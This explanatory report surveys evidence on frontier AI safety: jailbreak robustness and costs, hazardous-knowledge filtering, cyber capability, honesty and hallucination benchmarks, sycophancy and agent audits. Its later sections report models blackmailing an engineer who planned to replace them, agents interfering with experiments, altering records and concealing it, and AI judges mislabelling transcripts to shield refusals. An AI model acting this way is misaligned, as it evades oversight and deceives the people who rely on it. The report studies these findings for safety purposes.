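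| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

In 2026 AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The testers had more access than ordinary users have. Six hours is still a short time for a determined attacker, but far longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, so OpenAI may have extended its stronger protection to hacking.

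Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies admits. Attackers learn from each round, so a safeguard that takes six hours to defeat in 2026 may be better than one that took six hours in 2025. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, and an attacker who can automate the work may need little expert time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale that rates jailbreaks on how easy they are to find and use, and on how much they add to what an attacker could already do. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the baseline for the second rating moves as models improve, so the same score could mean something different in 2028.

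FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimates the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. The costs below also appear in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

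| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The zeros don't show that a model is secure. FAR.AI used attacks that anyone could assemble from mostly public material, and left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. Its test found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had broken it in six hours. Simple attacks no longer work on the best-defended models, but skilled attackers still succeed, and an attacker who fails with one model can switch to another.

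Newer models do not always have better safeguards, either. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Neither of two analyses suggests that more capable models are much harder to fool. AISI plotted models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, against their robustness, measured by how often attacks from a public competition succeeded. The fit had an *R²* of 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. That is a correlation of about 0.31, and Davies says the slope was positive, so the more capable models did slightly better. Ren and colleagues had found a negative correlation of about the same size for jailbreaks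 that people wrote.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. This can include training the model on attacks, at a cost that depends on the model's size. The plot can't prove this explanation, because it doesn't measure effort. The comparison within a single model is better evidence, because the model's capability was the same whatever testers asked about, yet the protection lasted about 30 times longer for biology, where developers had concentrated their work. The subject may explain part of the difference, since AISI notes that requests with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without hindering honest users.

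In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 32 models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. Training methods and the ability to reason before answering mattered more than size. The safest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was safer than a related model six times as large. Three models from the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year older. Li and colleagues think the gaps between model families reflect different investment in safety, though they didn't measure investment either. Their finding about reasoning suggests that some capabilities do improve safety, perhaps because a model that reasons has a chance to notice that it is about to do something harmful.

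Safeguards could be improving over time even if R² is low, since every model can become safer while robustness stays unrelated to capability within any one year. If the sample spans several years, steady improvement by all developers would tend to strengthen the correlation, because newer models are usually more capable. Improvement by only two or three developers might barely affect it. The competition also covered many kinds of harmful request, so a large improvement on biology requests alone might not show up in its results.

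### The same prompts, one generation later

A more direct way to measure change is to send the same prompts to successive models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports such a test of eight models that accept images as well as text, two from each of four developers. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was, and an attack counted as a success if the model produced any harmful content. The success rates in the table are averages of the paper's figures for prompts with and without images.

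| Older and newer model | Success rate, older | Success rate, newer | Change stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 5.5% | 26.8% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | Under 3% | About 19.5% | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 67.5% | 55% | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 34% | 34.4% | −5% |

The stated changes don't match the success rates. The rates imply a rise of about 21 percentage points for GPT and almost no change for Qwen. Both sets of figures show GPT and Claude getting worse and Pixtral getting better, so the directions of those changes are more reliable than their sizes.

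The newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often. A refusal counts as harmless, so a model that answers more often has more chances to write something a rater objects to. The first round also had 17 raters and the second had 12, and a stricter second group would have raised the later rates. Stricter raters can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pixtral's rate fell.

These results are compatible with AISI's. If capability has little effect on robustness, attacks should succeed more often on some new models and less often on others, as they did here. AISI's 40-fold increase in expert effort concerns biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, while Ford and colleagues sent single prompts about more ordinary wrongdoing. A developer can add a monitor for weapons requests and, in the same release, train the model to refuse other requests less often. GPT-5 and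 Claude Sonnet 4.5 also remained much safer than Pixtral Large on Ford and colleagues' prompts, so the order of the four families did not change.

A model can refuse fewer requests without causing more harm. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. OpenAI later reported a decline in jailbreak resistance for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that an improvement in one release may not last into the next.

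### Models that anyone can download

Most safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run a copy. AISI explains that the owner of a copy can cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any separate monitoring model. The developer can't ban that user, recall the copies, or repair a weakness found later. The published summary of Davies' talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

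To survive all this, a safeguard has to be part of the model itself, and training a model to refuse doesn't achieve that. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that several hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods of making models resist tampering. They tried instead to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material at all.

### Filtering hazardous biology from training data

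Scores on the WMDP weapons exam are strongly correlated with general capability, but this doesn't mean that capability requires knowledge of hazardous biology. Most models learn the hazardous material along with everything else because they are trained on similar collections of text, but O'Brien and colleagues changed the training text.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small language model in the last stage of training to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computing power needed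 for training by less than 1%.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the WMDP biology questions, where a model could not compare the possible answers. Their scores on other subjects, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could. This is good evidence that at least one dangerous kind of knowledge can be kept out of a model with little loss of general capability.

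The experiment has limits. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous topics, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could also retrain the model. WMDP tests knowledge of facts related to weapons, not the ability to make one. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed.

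Later work gives some reason to think that filtering scales well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the skills they wanted to keep. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power.

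Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers, unless the developer trains a second, unfiltered model. Two other methods are meant to avoid this problem by storing the sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that developers can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applied one of them to biology articles from Wikipedia. The method removed the unwanted knowledge and damaged other skills less than filtering did, but it needed more computing power. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a single training run can produce a model with removable modules whose abilities closely match those of separately filtered models. A developer could then give vetted laboratories the full version and everyone else the reduced one.

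The results are less encouraging for specialist models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model after filtering and that common techniques can recover it. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects did not necessarily last through further training. One possible reason is that dangerous viruses follow the same biochemical rules as harmless ones, so a model can infer a good deal about dangerous viruses from data on harmless ones.

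### Hacking and ordinary programming

Computer hacking probably overlaps with useful skills even more. To find a security hole, a programmer reads the code, works out how it behaves and looks for inputs that its author didn't expect. Programmers do much the same when they fix ordinary bugs. A filter could remove texts about known attacks, but removing the underlying skill would also make a model much less useful for programming. This difference doesn't appear in WMDP scores, because they track capability about as closely for cyberattacks as for biology.

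AISI's measurements suggest that hacking skill is growing about as fast as general capability. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Epoch AI's general index implies a similar doubling time of 4.3 months for METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, because AISI requires a model to succeed 80% of the time and METR usually requires 50%. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded AISI's trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

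AISI later spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to be able to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same year, failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that the network had no human defenders and that AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards. The test therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

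Developers that can't remove the skill have to control who uses it and for what. Refusal is a blunt tool here, because the owner of a network and a burglar may ask for exactly the same help. Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos to the public, and OpenAI offered a cyber version of GPT-5.5 only to security professionals. (A model may also use such skills without a malicious user, which safeguards against misuse are not designed to prevent.)

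Restricting access works only until open-weight models catch up. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widespread. If the gap stays this small, defenders will have about half a year before similar hacking skill is available in models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

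## Accuracy and honesty

Safeguards matter when a user means harm, but most users only want a true answer. A model can give them a false one because it lacks the correct information, or despite having it. More knowledge should make the first failure rarer, but has no obvious effect on the second.

A statement is *accurate* if it matches the world and *honest* if it matches what the speaker believes. A model that believes and repeats an error from an old textbook is honest but inaccurate. A model that calls a drug dangerous in one conversation and writes an advertisement calling it safe in another is dishonest, even if it knows a lot about medicine. A *hallucination* is a falsehood the model states confidently when it could have said it didn't know. It is usually a guess rather than a lie, because the model has no firm belief to contradict.

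### Lying under pressure

Benchmarks such as TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately, using 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to lie. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as having to write a press statement.

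In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, though Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things as people do. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. A claim made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies. Comparing the belief with the facts gives the model's accuracy, so the same test measures both accuracy and honesty.

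The labels are fairly reliable. They matched human labels in 86% of a sample. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last statement was true, its answers matched the labels in 84% of cases.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of scenarios, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%), with honesty measured as the share of scenarios without a lie.

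That second figure exaggerates the decline in honesty, because a model with no consistent beliefs can't lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13% of scenarios, half as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it was explicitly honest in only 14%, compared with 48% for Claude. When Ren and colleagues left out cases where a model had no consistent belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they ran each scenario ten times and counted a single lie as a failure.

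In the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a commenter suggested excluding evasions too and comparing lies only with honest answers. The table makes this comparison for the Qwen 2.5 models, which come from one developer and differ mainly in size.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Honest | Lies | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 16% | 15% | 49% |
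| 1.5 | 29% | 26% | 27% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% | 34% | 52% |
| 7 | 52% | 29% | 39% | 57% |
| 14 | 64% | 27% | 48% | 64% |
| 32 | 64% | 29% | 44% | 60% |
| 72 | 66% | 23% | 49% | 68% |

Accuracy tripled from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of lies rose from about half to two-thirds. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random under pressure would also contradict itself about half the time, so the smallest models were not especially honest. The larger models seem to have been better at working out which answer the situation called for and giving it.

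This is close to an objection a reader made in the comments on *AISN #49*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter that presented the benchmark. More capable models may just be better at playing whatever role a prompt implies, in which case "dishonesty" is a misleading name for what MASK measures. But a false press statement can mislead readers even if the model was only playing a press officer, so the measure still matters for safety.

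Size also matters less than how a company trains its models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally accurate, at 80% and 82%, but among answers that were either honest or lies, the share of lies fell from 55% to 36%.

### Newer honesty scores

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished scenarios, so developers can't train on them. In October 2026 the best honesty score was 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, a model from 2025, scored 95%. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scored 79%, while o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, scored 47 to 50%. Giving o3-mini more time to reason didn't help, although reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%.

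A LessWrong post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, uses later MASK results to reach the opposite conclusion from Ren and colleagues. It concedes that the correlation is weak, that the best models score near the maximum, and that a model could raise its score by becoming more evasive. This correlation and the one Ren and colleagues found probably both depend heavily on which companies' models are in the sample.

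Accuracy has risen in Anthropic's recent models while honesty has stayed level. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's tests, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, compared with about 46% for the company's previous best model. Mythos Preview's score of 95.4% on MASK, an honesty test, only equalled the previous best, though a score that high has little room to rise. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored 92%, according to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

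Other developers' models scored much lower on honesty. xAI's programming model Grok Code Fast 1, released in 2025, had a lying rate of 71.9% on MASK. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that this exceeded the 50% limit the company had set itself a week earlier. xAI wrote in the model card that the result was not a serious concern, because it didn't expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on a modified version of the test, down from Grok 4's 43%, and suggests that better instruction-following may explain the improvement.

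xAI has since changed the scoring so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. Under the new rule, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. Better training, the new rule or both could explain the fall from 27%, so these figures say little about the trend.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training produces hallucinations and ordinary grading preserves them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

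A model first learns to imitate a large collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model must see it in the text, usually more than once, to learn it. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which this kind of training encourages. The bound would not apply to a model that refused to answer whenever it was uncertain.

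Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer on a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know".

| Points for a wrong answer | Expected score if the model guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 |
| −3 | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. If a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest, its expected score is 720 points if it guesses and 600 if it abstains. A 1-point penalty for each wrong answer would lower its expected score from guessing to 440.

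Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model with confidence *p* then gains by answering when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 75% gives a penalty of 3. (The paper's text gives 2 for the latter, which doesn't match its formula.) Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests wouldn't outweigh all the others.

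The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scoring influences training. Companies also train on user ratings and their own tests, and users may prefer confident answers too.

### Tests that give credit for abstaining

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the two main measures are

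net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is how often the model gave a wrong answer on the questions it did not get fully right, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of all answers were false.

The table combines launch results, figures for Gemini 3 Pro from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, and late-2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones using the formulas above. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

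| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22%* | 26% | −6* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31%* | 49%* | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49%* | 81% | −10* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40%* | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 |

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues concluded that general capability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate.

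Net scores then rose quickly, and better abstention accounts for much of the gain. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is only slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, on a harder set of questions, but its share of wrong answers is about an eighth as large. On the original questions, Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, and Grok 4.20 had a rate of 17% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from April 2026. The timing fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, since developers now had a prominent test that rewarded abstention. But several other things changed that year, including the models' ability to reason.

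The most accurate model still doesn't have the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the late-2026 results, 4%, but it missed the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a very small model and presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

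Accuracy and hallucination can also rise together within one company's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. The company also found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with the user against the evidence. It resembles lying when the model would have given a neutral questioner the right answer. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer, and a similar pattern appeared in the 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks with capability. People tend to like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can reward flattery, much as exam scoring rewards guesses.

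Developers now train models against sycophancy. At xAI, for example, a second model rates how bad an undesirable reply is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. The table shows three successive models. The Grok 4.1 figures come from xAI's model cards, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* and Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*. Ranges cover different versions of the same model.

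| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 46–49% | 27% |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| Answers users with opposite beliefs very differently | 36% | – | 35–38% |
| Endorses a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

Sycophancy rose and then fell within a few releases, so it can't simply follow capability. Grok 4.1 topped a test of emotional intelligence, and The Decoder suggests that greater empathy may have come with more flattery. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that training for honesty reduced deception, yet the finished model lied slightly more than Grok 4. Other parts of the training could have increased deception.

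The result in the third row of the table hardly changed. The misleading-hint test uses questions with one right answer, and a user might wrongly suggest, for example, that baking soda contains nitrogen. The opposite-beliefs test uses more open questions, such as what to think of UFO sightings, and compares the replies to a believer and a sceptic. Training seems to have taught the model to stick to facts without making it less likely to adapt its opinions to the user. Some of that adaptation may be harmless, since a believer and a sceptic may need different explanations.

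Results from other developers and testers are mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. But the blog post *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that a Beijing institute found sycophancy in nearly all of 22 leading models. xAI reported a sycophancy rate below 0.1% on its latest internal test, so either sycophancy has nearly disappeared from its models or the test has become too easy.

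### What knowledge can fix

For factual questions, the formulas above give

share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of the rest (its hallucination rate), so about 40% of all its replies were wrong. Raising its accuracy to 68% at the same hallucination rate would have reduced that share to 28%, while lowering its hallucination rate to 11% at the same accuracy would have reduced it to 5%.

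A model that learns more will tell fewer falsehoods even if its developer does nothing to improve its honesty, provided it doesn't start guessing more often. This effect is strongest for common misconceptions and widely published facts. But no model will know every stranger's birthday, and on questions like that, avoiding falsehoods depends on whether training taught the model to admit ignorance.

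Knowing more may not make a model lie or flatter less. A model has to know the truth before it can lie about it, which is partly why the smallest models tested on MASK lied so little. If training rewards staying in character or pleasing the user more than telling the truth, a more capable model can get better at staying in character and pleasing the user. The large differences between companies, and between successive models from one company, suggest that developers can change how much a model lies or flatters by changing what they reward.

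## Misconduct by AI agents

An AI *agent* uses tools to carry out tasks. Like a chatbot, it can lie to its user, but it can also delete files, send emails and change a company's records, often without anyone checking each step. Agents have behaved much better on their developers' main tests since mid-2025. But testers who change the scenarios still find serious misconduct, and in 2026 agents attacked the systems of several real organisations.

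### How an automated audit works

Much of the evidence for improvement comes from *automated audits*, in which AI models test other models. A researcher describes a situation, such as an assistant that shops on the dark web. An auditor model plays the user, makes up the files and messages that the target model sees, and tries to get the target to misbehave. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sabotage, help with misuse and other misconduct.

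In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. An auditor model conversed with the models under test, working from 250 starting instructions, and a judge model scored the transcripts. The scores average about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. The auditor and the judge were both versions of Claude Opus 4, which was also one of the models under test, though the judge rarely knew which model's transcript it was reading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with misuse, but OpenAI's o3 generally did as well as Anthropic's models or better, so the judge did not simply favour Anthropic's models.

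Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting instructions. If a developer added harsher instructions, a model's score would worsen even though the model hadn't changed. Only comparisons between models on the same version of the audit are very informative.

An AI judge can also be biased by what its labels will be used for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested this with transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to label whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. When told that correct labels would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls, compared with 17% when told that the labels would strengthen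 the refusals. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but it gave no valid label in 76% of calls, mostly because it declined to. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors, although the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. The experiment suggests that a judge may be lenient when a model misbehaves for a cause the judge also supports. It doesn't invalidate earlier audits, because an ordinary audit doesn't tell the judge that its scores will be used to train away behaviour it approves of.

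### Audit scores since 2025

AI models' conduct seems to have worsened before it improved. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, behaved in several worrying ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations. Leike feared that more of this training would make models behave worse.

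AI models' scores on misconduct audits improved during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, misbehaved much less than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) credits competition between the companies for the improvement, but treats xAI as an exception.

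Anthropic's own tests showed further gains in 2026. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and performed similarly to Mythos Preview, the company's best-aligned model. On a test of destructive actions, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card. In another test, which supplied the beginning of a response that was already going wrong, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases, compared with 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6.

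Anthropic's models therefore behaved better as they became more capable. The company also put more effort into safety training over the same period, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from capability and how much from training. Its experiments on blackmail come closer to separating the two causes.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero.

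*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the technical version of that account, attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have behaved like the AI characters in the text it had learned from, including science fiction. Consistent with this, misconduct increased when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

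The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The table gives the average misconduct rate across three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | 30 million | about 3% |
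| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every row started from the same model, so differences in capability can't explain much of the result. A developer could greatly change how the model behaved by choosing different training examples. Leike notes that such changes can make a model's behavior better or worse, and that it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious Claude.

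The last row is the most encouraging. In those training examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The examples did not resemble the tests, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely did. They also improved scores on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced measured blackmail but did not improve the audit scores, so a developer who relied on it could hide a problem without fixing it.

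Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 received this training, which makes the blackmail rates of zero in later Claude models more convincing. But the blackmail scenario became famous, and later models may have been trained on text about it or recognised it as a test.

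### New scenarios in 2026

Lynch and colleagues tested models in three new scenarios to look for failures that the old tests would miss. In the first, an agent at an AI company has ethical objections to an experiment it must run. In the second, a company founder wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and orders its agent to drop the matter. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 judge the transcripts. The table gives the number of runs with misconduct for some of the models.

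| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Altered records to hide evidence | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |

Across the three scenarios, Opus 4.6 misbehaved about twice as often as Opus 4.5, and the next two versions misbehaved less often than either. Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 11 of its 19 runs. Most other models told the team what they had done, which makes the damage much easier to repair.

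These results show that good scores on one set of scenarios don't carry over reliably to another. They aren't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because the researchers refined each scenario until particular models failed, so a model they worked on less may look safer than it is. Also, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 15%. The results don't show that agents have got worse since 2025 either, because the oldest model tested, Opus 4.5, already belonged to the improved generation.

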